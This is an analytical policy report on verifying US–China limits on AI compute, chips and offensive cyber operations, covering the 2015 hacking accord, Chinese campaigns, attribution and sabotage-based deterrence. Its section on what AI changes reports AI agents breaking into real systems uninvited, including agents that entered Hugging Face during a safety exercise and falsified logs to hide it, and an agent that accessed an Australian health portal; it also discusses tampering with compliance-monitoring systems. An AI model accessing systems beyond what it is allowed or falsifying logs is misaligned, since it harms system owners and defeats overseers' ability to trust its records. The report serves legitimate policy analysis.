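*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for combining such checks. It is a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence, three technical and three that depend on people, for checking compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The next table gives the state of each layer, and of reruns and satellites.

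| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | In use; weak below about 10,000 H100s |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a declaration | Could start soon; a good liar may pass |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use; hard to share or prove to others |
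| Rerunning declared work | Whether a declared run was genuine | Possible in principle; needs protection against fake code and data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs sensors and better estimates of how much power each kind of work uses |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether a cluster did only what its owner declared | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
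| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Basic versions are common; versions that can withstand a state are not ready |

MIRI's team relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip features that could hold up against a capable government working in secret. The team saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. The features also raise a problem of trust that more engineering may not solve. Beijing would have to believe that an American chip reports accurately and contains no backdoor for American spies, and Washington would need the same assurance about a Chinese chip. Externally attached devices may be easier to accept because both sides could take them apart first.

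The two countries could check each other's training work without exposing its details by jointly guarding a small computer cluster that reruns the work and reports only whether the results match. The soft covers placed over warheads under New START served the same purpose. But someone would have to build the cluster, and experts from both countries would have to try to break into it before either government relied on it.

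Until the technical methods mature, inspectors could only watch known sites, talk to people and order chips switched off when they were unsure what the chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the dependable fallback at declared sites, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building at once. A government might accept shutdowns at a commercial data centre, but it would be much less likely to accept them at one its air force was using.

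### Better algorithms

Engineers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the figure for language models at about 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

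If a model needs 10^24 FLOP today, an equally good one in three years would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the slowest of these rates, 4 × 10^22 at a factor of 3 per year, and 7 × 10^21 at the fastest. The last figure is below the level at which MIRI's draft would require a report. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

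One reply is to lower the cap as methods improve, but this pushes it towards sizes too small for inspectors to find. MIRI's reply is to restrict research into better methods. A third reply is that a cap can still help keep either army from getting far ahead while both sides improve their algorithms, provided that neither makes a large discovery and keeps it secret. Better algorithms are a greater problem for MIRI's aim of stopping anybody from building a certain kind of AI, because they would eventually let someone build it under the cap.

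### Scattered chips

A developer could split a training run among many sites, each too small to have to be declared. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 30 days if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency, or in 60 days if it halved efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in exempting small clusters from monitoring, because progress in distributed training keeps making such clusters more useful.

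Under MIRI's draft, clusters networked to work together count as one, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to discover the network. Tracking the chips from the factory would help more, since sixty small clusters need as many chips as one large one, and more people would know about them. Splitting compute among small clusters to evade the limit therefore worries verifiers most in the first years of an agreement, when many old chips are still missing from the register.

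### Running models as well as training them

A cap on training compute does not limit how many copies of a model an army runs, or for how long. Both countries already have models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. An army could also use a stolen model without training it. Even if an army could not train anything larger, it could buy more chips and run existing models on them to search more satellite images or look for more software flaws.

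The American rule goes further than MIRI's cap by restricting access to computing power for both training and running models, except for recommender systems. A reciprocal agreement could cover both uses by capping each country's total stock of chips. That would be easier to check than a limit on training, because inspectors could count the chips without finding out what they compute, but it would affect hospitals and shops as well as armies.

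Negotiators could also try to separate training from running models. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips, so a site with slow connections could run models but not train them, though new training methods might change that. MIRI's team was unsure how well anyone could monitor running models for dangerous uses, and expected this to become harder as models improved. In August 2025, the team thought existing models were not yet capable enough for gaps in this monitoring to undermine the agreement. That judgement is now more than a year old and probably too optimistic.

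### Chips made in China

The case for counting chips at the factory is strongest where the factories belong to TSMC and its suppliers. China is building its own supply chain, and its government could keep foreign inspectors out. A chip factory is too large to hide, but outsiders can't see how many working chips it makes. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI chips. If 30% of the chips work, it produces 180,000 a month, and if half work, it produces 300,000. An American estimate that assumed the lower figure when the higher one was true would miss 120,000 chips a month, enough to fill a large data centre.

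The November rule may make this worse. It leaves foreign factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for designers based in China, which gives those designers another reason to use Chinese plants whose records foreigners do not see.

China could solve the problem by admitting inspectors, who might not have to enter the production line. They could count finished chips at the gates of a packaging plant, much as American monitors checked what left the missile plant at Votkinsk. Washington could also use the count to judge how well its export controls were working, so Beijing has a strong reason to refuse while those controls remain.

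## Can limits on offensive cyber operations be agreed and checked?

The United States and China have agreed to limit hacking once, in September 2015, when they promised not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies. Chinese intrusions fell, but the decline had begun more than a year earlier, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. The two governments could probably agree not to attack a few kinds of target, such as hospitals. They could not check such a limit by inspection, because an attacker who reveals a hidden tool can no longer use it. Each would have to rely on what it found in its own networks, and often could not prove who had put it there or why.

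### The 2015 accord

The accord followed an American threat of sanctions. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese people and companies. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi arrived the following week. The Council on Foreign Relations later judged that the threat seemed to have worked. In Conconi's terms this was close to participation linkage, since Washington threatened an economic penalty to bring Beijing into an agreement on hacking.

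According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether a theft broke this promise therefore depended on its purpose. For example, a Chinese unit would break it by copying the plans of a jet engine for a state-owned manufacturer, but not by copying the same plans to learn how to shoot the jet down.

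The accord did not cover ordinary espionage. Hackers linked to China had recently stolen records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke of the operation with some admiration. The accord also left out offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into a power company to be able to shut it down, because that would not have been theft of intellectual property.

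Obama and Xi described the promise differently at their press conference, transcribed in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama limited it to theft "for commercial advantage". Xi, speaking through an interpreter, ruled out online theft of intellectual property without that limit.

The accord set out its procedures in more detail than the one sentence published about the incident channel in 2026. Each side agreed to answer requests for information about malicious activity and to help investigate it. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and officials could use a hotline if a request stalled. The ministers met three times by the end of 2016. But the accord gave neither side a way to verify that the thefts had stopped. Obama said the question was whether actions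 would follow the words, and he kept the sanctions available.

### A decline that began in 2014

The best-known evidence on the accord is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 cases in which they had broken into a network, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures of more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. (The months add up to far more than 262, so FireEye must have counted a long intrusion again in every month it lasted.)

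The monthly count had fallen by more than 40% by July 2015, two months before the accord. FireEye concluded that several factors had contributed. Xi was centralising the military's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail from early 2013. In May 2014, around the time the decline began, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial espionage. In FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), a FireEye analyst said China was "recalculating" its use of espionage rather than giving it up.

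The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, when Washington was threatening sanctions and officials were preparing for the summit, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The accord could still have contributed, because a government may well start keeping a promise before announcing it. FireEye suggested that Beijing might have ordered a pause to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit, but that alone would not explain why the count was still low eight months later. Some Obama officials credited American pressure as a whole, including the 2014 charges, MIT Technology Review reports. They may be right, and we cannot use the FireEye data to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the threat behind it.

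FireEye also counted intrusions of every kind, not just the commercial theft that the accord banned, and Lawfare, a legal affairs site, questioned how much the count showed about such theft. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the accord. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software, which could help a missile designer or a commercial rival. FireEye said it could not classify such a case without knowing how the data were used. It also saw mainly its own customers' networks, so it might have mistaken a group that had learned to hide better for one that had stopped.

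Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that in June 2016 American security executives and government advisers still thought China appeared to be keeping its 2015 promise. But in December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets from dozens of companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior American officials said this violated the promise. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of fabricating the facts. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose from a quarrel over hacking. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls China's compliance with the deal poor.

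The accord had some influence beyond the two countries. G20 leaders adopted similar wording two months later, and Burke (2021), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, credits the accord with laying the foundation for an international norm against commercial cyber theft.

### What a new limit could forbid

A ban on attacking certain targets would avoid part of the difficulty of checking the 2015 accord, because investigators can identify which network an intruder entered more easily than they can learn a thief's purpose. The two governments could start from a United Nations expert report they welcomed in 2015, which set out voluntary norms for states, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure in breach of international law. But that norm may not cover an intruder who sits undetected in a power company's network, ready to act, without having damaged anything yet.

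| Possible limit | What each side would give up | How a breach might appear |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion into nuclear command systems | A source of warning about launch preparations | Any intruder at all, if the victim finds one |
| No attacks on hospitals | Very little | A visible outage, which criminals could also have caused |
| No attacks on power grids in peacetime | A means of coercion short of war | A visible outage, which could be an accident |
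| No planting of access in civilian infrastructure | Wartime options prepared in advance | Hidden access that may look like spying |
| Notice of accidents | Secrecy about one's own failures | Silence, which the victim may never notice |

A ban on cyber operations against nuclear command systems could cover spying as well as sabotage. An intruder in the network that carries launch orders might only be reading messages, but the victim could reasonably fear that the orders would not get through. If the agreement forbade any intrusion, nobody would have to decide whether the intruder was spying or preparing sabotage. The governments would still have to define the protected systems, some of which probably carry orders for conventional forces too. A government that found an intruder might also keep quiet, since a public accusation would reveal a weakness in its deterrent.

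Hospitals are the easiest target to agree not to attack because attacking them brings little military advantage. Their main attackers are criminals who demand ransoms, so a useful agreement would have to require each government to act against such criminals on its own territory as well as restrain its armed forces.

Limits on attacking power grids are harder to agree on, because armies expect to attack grids in war. Both governments might accept a ban on peacetime attacks, but attackers often need months or years to get into a grid and learn how it works, so they often have to prepare for a wartime attack in peacetime. A ban that allowed this preparation would leave the danger that most worries both governments. Banning the preparation too would require each government to give up a wartime option without being able to tell whether the other had done so.

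An agreement to notify each other of accidents would not restrict either country's operations. CNAS asks what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, a case in which both sides might want a quick explanation.

Analysts disagree about whether to attempt such limits yet. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has suggested that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the next stage of talks can't deliver this. They propose that experts exchange methods for testing and containing models that could help attackers, with neither side's actions conditional on the other's. That seems more achievable, but it would not limit either military's hacking.

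Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argues in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China has a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and gave access to the model only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Lee's reason is that Chinese officials, who at first suspected hype, began to worry that American companies would have powerful tools while Chinese telephone and transport networks stayed exposed.

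### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American officials distinguish two large Chinese hacking campaigns by their apparent aims. In Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, took call records and listened to some conversations of political figures. Telephone companies hold information that spies want, so this was espionage, of a kind the 2015 accord did not forbid.

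Volt Typhoon targeted utilities, transport and other infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies said that the group had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years, and that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, found that the group was still breaking into electricity, oil and gas companies in 2025. Its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, said the group had reached the systems that control utilities' industrial processes, according to SoylentNews. In his view, the information it took had no use as intellectual property and was useful only for disruption or destruction. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but its reasoning is sound, because information such as a water pump's control settings has few uses except to somebody who wants to stop the pump.

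The distinction between spying and preparing for disruption is less clear in newer evidence. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon had used a hidden network of hacked routers and other devices for about three years. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) notes that most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, which are also natural targets for espionage. Lumen inferred that the group was preparing for disruption partly because it concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, where many of the networks serve American forces in the Pacific. The lead researcher warned that the findings were not a complete count of the group's activity. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US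 crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that, according to sources, the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

In ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet*, the security strategist Gabrielle Hempel says that intruders with lasting access to a network can collect intelligence and could later use the same access for disruption. Salt Typhoon, for example, could in principle have cut off telephone calls as well as listened to them. Investigators can say what an intruder has done so far, and judge from the site and the stolen data what the intrusion was probably for, but a change of orders could turn a spying operation into an attack within minutes.

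### China's accusations

China denies American accusations of hacking and makes similar ones against the United States. After the US government seized internet domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on 27 August 2026 that the American statement lacked evidence. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reports that China warned Washington against "smearing" it.

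In *China rejects US cyber smear*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) writes that Lin accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into China's National Time Service Center and planting the means to disrupt it. The centre keeps the standard time that power, telephone and financial networks rely on. China's Ministry of State Security first announced the intrusion in October 2025, and Lin said the United States had never responded. Chinese investigators also blame the NSA for attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. A Chinese expert told Feng that a group operating from the United States had been stealing secrets from AI and semiconductor companies since 2023.

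Feng's sources are the Chinese government, an unnamed expert and a Chinese security company, so they are no more neutral than American officials are about Volt Typhoon. The general charge is still credible, because Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed NSA spying on a very large scale, including in China, and journalists have traced the Stuxnet software that damaged Iranian centrifuges to the United States and Israel.

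If both governments are right about each other, each has planted access in the other's networks that it could give up in a deal. Neither will admit this publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting it at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, with remarks that the Americans took as linking the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. Such a private hint can serve as a warning, but negotiators would need much more detail to agree on what each side should remove.

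### Secret tools and slow attribution

New START inspectors could count warheads under soft covers that hid their details, but there is no known equivalent for hacking tools. Many tools depend on a software flaw that the target does not know about, so declaring the flaw would let the target fix it. Similarly, if China listed the networks where it had planted access, American engineers would know which ones to clean. A government also could not prove that it had destroyed a tool, because it could keep a copy on a memory stick.

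Victims would therefore have to provide the evidence of cheating and establish who was responsible, a task specialists call attribution. FireEye says it never has a "smoking gun" and builds its case from many small clues. It considers an operation's scale and likely cost, its targets, and whether its tools are common or distinctive. It also looks for slips, such as a program's language settings or the hours when the hackers work. An attacker can fake some of these clues to incriminate someone else.

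Even when investigators know where a group is, they may not know who directs it. FireEye describes the Chinese groups as a mixture of officials, soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that an intruder in a power company is Chinese, 80% sure that the government directed the work if so, and 80% sure that the purpose was to prepare an attack if the government directed it. They are then only about 58% sure (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) that China has broken a ban on planting access. That might justify a complaint, but it would hardly justify ending a treaty, especially one in a package that false alarms would weaken further.

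Attribution can also take years. The case that Lin dismissed concerned a group called QTFY, which had worked through a private company in Nanjing since 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. The FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019 but did not expose it until August 2026. American officials may have been confident of the attribution much earlier and stayed silent to keep watching the group, but an arms control partner would still have had to wait seven years for an explanation.

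The FBI can disrupt hackers without China's consent, but the results may not last. In September 2024 it dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices linked to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that investigators found a server for one of the company's hacking tools running in March 2026. Volt Typhoon's hidden network was forming while the FBI was breaking up the previous one, and the group can rebuild a chain of hacked devices in less than two minutes.

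The 2015 duty to answer requests might be more useful in a new agreement than inspections. If American investigators traced an attack to a server in Shanghai, and Chinese police seized the server the same day and shared its contents, that would be some evidence that the Chinese government was not behind the attack. A refusal would be weaker evidence of government involvement, because China might be protecting an unrelated spying operation on the same server.

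### What AI changes

AI lets fewer people attack more targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The intruders got in only a few times, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

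The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks on company networks. In April 2026 it reported that a preview version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-guarded one. Developers have since released stronger models.

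If many groups use the same few models, their tools and habits will probably become less distinctive, which would make attacks harder to attribute. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its customers ask for, which is how Anthropic found the campaign. Records of these requests could become important evidence in a dispute between governments, although each would distrust records kept by the other's companies. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no such records with the developer.

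AI agents have also broken into real systems when nobody intended an attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide it. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from two US government agencies and tried to hack the website of a third.

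The 2015 wording would not have covered such cases, because no government had conducted or knowingly supported them. A company that did not know what its agent was doing could break a new ban on entering hospital or grid networks. The agreement would need a separate rule for accidents. That rule might require the government concerned to give prompt notice and help with repairs, and treat the accident as a violation only if the government failed to do so.

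### The Australian portal and a warning line

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 shows how much time a warning line could save. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Documents the Australian government later gave parliament, set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days later.

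| Period in 2026 | Days | Could a warning line have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August, before OpenAI's record | 54 | No |
| 12 August to 10 September, before OpenAI told Australia | 29 | Yes, if OpenAI had first told its own government |
| 10 to 19 September, before the prime minister's office heard | 9 | Yes, mostly |

A line could therefore have saved at most 38 of the 92 days. The last nine would have been the easiest to save. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. A duty officer with a list of people to call could have passed it on within an hour.

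OpenAI would have had to act differently to save the 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If a domestic rule had required OpenAI to report within three days of 12 August, and the governments had passed the warning on at once, the delay would still have been 57 days.

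The incident channel does not cover Australia. Triolo told VOA that the likely trigger for a report was an agent's unauthorised access to a system in either country. Under that trigger, Washington would have had to report the intrusion if the agent had entered a Chinese health portal on the same dates. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, so China might never have heard about such an intrusion under a threshold based on harm.

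The 54 days before OpenAI knew about the intrusion could have been the most dangerous. If China had found the intruder in July, suspected the NSA and used the channel to ask, American officials could have checked with their own agencies and honestly replied that the United States was not responsible. Once OpenAI found the record in August, that reply would have looked like a lie. A safer answer would have been that no American agency had ordered the intrusion and that officials were asking the AI companies to search their logs.

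## Would a limit in one area hold without limits in the others?

A rule requiring human control of weapons would probably hold without a cap on training compute, and the cap could hold without it. The cap depends more on restraint in cyber operations than on the weapons rule, because hackers could steal trained models or tamper with the systems that verify compliance. But some strategists want each country to keep the ability to hack the other's AI projects, to deter either from racing ahead.

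A limit in one area depends on a limit in another if a country could use the unrestricted area to regain the advantage it gave up, if inspectors could not verify the first limit without the second, or if a breach of the second would lead a government to abandon the first. The United States and China have not jointly tried real limits in any of these areas, so most of the answers are inferences from how the technology works. But events since 2024 give some direct evidence on whether a dispute in one area ends a commitment in another.

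### Autonomous weapons and compute

A cap on training compute would barely affect many autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone's recognition software uses 10 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to train on it. Training on 10 million images, with 100 passes through the set, would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than a day. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, among the strictest proposals, leaves training runs unmonitored below 10^22 FLOP, more than 300 times the compute in this example.

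Large models matter more for planning and command. An essay on China-US Focus describes the US and Chinese militaries exploring AI that combines intelligence from many sources, helps commanders decide, and allocates firepower across services and regions. It predicts that AI will affect the military balance more at this level. The chatbot that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship was a large language model, as Biddle notes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026). A rule requiring human control of weapons would not have covered a chatbot that writes reports, and a new compute cap would not have removed a model that already existed.

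A cap would slow the next generation of planning models but do little to stop armies from adapting the current one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (word fragment) of text. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of military writing would therefore take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, also far below 10^22.

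A human-control rule would still restrict weapons if compute stayed unlimited. An army with better models might propose 1,000 targets an hour instead of 100, but officers would still have to approve them. They might do so carelessly, but that problem would remain under a compute cap and is a reason to define approval more tightly. The two limits would also be checked largely separately, the human-control rule through decision logs from military units and the compute cap through chip registers from factories and data centres.

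The dispute over the American rule on remote access to chips did not prevent the Shenzhen understanding on human control. But that understanding was a declaration that did not require either army to give up weapons, and the same dispute might have prevented a limit that did.

Beijing might refuse a limit on autonomous drones while Washington restricts China's access to chips. Udinmwen quotes Bessent as saying that China's own chip technology is "probably many years behind", but Chinese companies make most of the world's civilian drones. Chinese planners could therefore see the limit as giving up a strength while the United States kept its lead in chips. But the limit might hurt the United States more. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous craft because China had more ships and missiles. American forces would also fight far from home and rely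 on radio links that China could jam, so they may need autonomy more than Chinese forces do.

### Stolen and copied models

A compute cap restricts the training of new models, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing a trained one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which an intruder sending out a gigabit a second could copy in about four and a half hours. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and thought well-resourced states could access their information. OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but they did so after their own models had escaped, which is a different problem from theft.

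If both countries capped compute, the most valuable things to steal would at first be models trained before the cap began. The United States would probably have more of these, so theft would erode its remaining lead and give it a reason not to sign. Later, stolen training methods would matter more, because a better method produces a better model from the same permitted compute.

A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, it asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Center for American Progress reports that White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of this after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It also reports that the US government issued a warning about distillation in September. Training an existing model of 30 billion parameters on 100 billion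 tokens of answers would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval for that run but would not forbid it. A ban on hacking might not prevent distillation either, since the copier may be using an ordinary customer account.

A compute cap needs well-defended laboratories, and these may be easier to get than a promise not to steal, because a company can do a good deal to protect its models without a treaty. For example, if it limited outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which would give its security staff longer to notice. Unlike the 2015 accord on trade secrets, a promise not to steal models could cover theft for any purpose, but the victim would still have to discover the theft and prove who did it.

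The systems that monitor the cap also need protection. If hackers deleted 10,000 chips from the shared register, or made a power meter show that a busy data centre was idle, inspectors would miss a violation. Hackers could also plant false readings to make an honest government look guilty. Keeping separate copies of the register and using equipment with no internet connection would reduce the danger. The two governments could also promise not to break into or tamper with the monitoring systems for any purpose, much as Washington and Moscow promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites.

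A ban on all hacking would make the compute cap harder to check, because governments use cyber-espionage to look for secret data centres and false declarations. Negotiators would therefore have to protect the monitoring systems and the models from hacking while tolerating some spying on the companies that own the models. The two are hard to separate, since a spy who can read a laboratory's messages may be close to copying its models.

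A cyber limit depends on a compute cap much less than a compute cap depends on a cyber limit. Without a cap, an army could run more models to search for software flaws, but the cyber limit would still forbid it to attack a protected hospital. The army would be better prepared to attack if the agreement ended, and it could cheat more easily.

### Sabotage as a way to enforce restraint

A cyber ban could also remove the threat of cyberattack as a way of enforcing restraint on AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping that option. They argue that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, perhaps by locating their hidden nuclear launchers, so the rivals would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project.

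Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A state would first spy on its rival's project. It could then covertly sabotage the project, such as by stealing the model, corrupting its training or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres and their power plants, then strike them with missiles, and finally threaten a wider war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to improve their cyber methods so they can avoid using missiles.

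They also doubt that states would keep an AI treaty without the threat of force, because militaries want the most dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, which would make a mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre less likely.

If both sides obeyed a broad cyber ban, they would have no option between spying on a rival AI project and striking it with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a similar case, in which AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. It concludes that deterrence would then depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies mainly on inspections, allows for disrupting a dangerous project if other pressure fails.

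*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's work well enough and could sabotage it. It cites earlier sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. These cases are good evidence that states will try sabotage, but weaker evidence that it stops a determined government, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have.

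MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy. If a developer lost five days' work to each attack, an attacker would have to succeed 20 times to double the length of a 100-day run. In what MIRI describes as a limited sample of tabletop exercises, players acting for the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, but MIRI had not seen this halt AI development.

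A threat to delay a project may not deter a government that expects a huge prize. Suppose the government values dominance at 100, the project costs 10, and it has a 20% chance of finishing despite sabotage. The attempt is worth 10 on average (0.2 × 100 − 10), while giving up is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival goes ahead, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. If the government in the example had to spend another 15 just to keep its 20% chance, the attempt would be worth −5, so it would do better to stop. The threat can work, but only if protection is expensive or the saboteur can impose some further loss.

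Another objection is that governments may not know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a real advance, or sabotage normal work it mistook for a threat. MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular, because a government would need inspectors to see whether a rival had crossed the line, but would have to threaten the rival convincingly to get them.

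Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems that design the next generation without human help. They say that in most projections such a fleet would need months or years to produce far more capable AI, which would leave time to intervene. MIRI doubts that the line would be so visible, because AI research is being automated in small steps. According to the Center for American Progress, a leading laboratory was saying by September 2026 that its models had begun to contribute to and automate the development of their successors. That falls short of full automation, but it shows how a project could approach the line without any single step clearly justifying an attack.

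Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague lines can deter. They note that no cyberattack has brought down the US power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly how destructive an attack must be to provoke a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because China and Russia have had little reason to black out the United States while at peace with it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack unmistakably crosses a line and devastating retaliation is highly likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it can work without retaliation, even if the victim never learns who did it. But the victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

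In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks threats of sabotage are the greater danger. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that mutual suspicion would leave both ready to attack at the slightest provocation. He expects AI to improve in many uneven steps, so no single advance would let one side dominate. He therefore proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, instead of threatening sabotage, and that they do more to protect AI systems and society in general. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI harder to disrupt.

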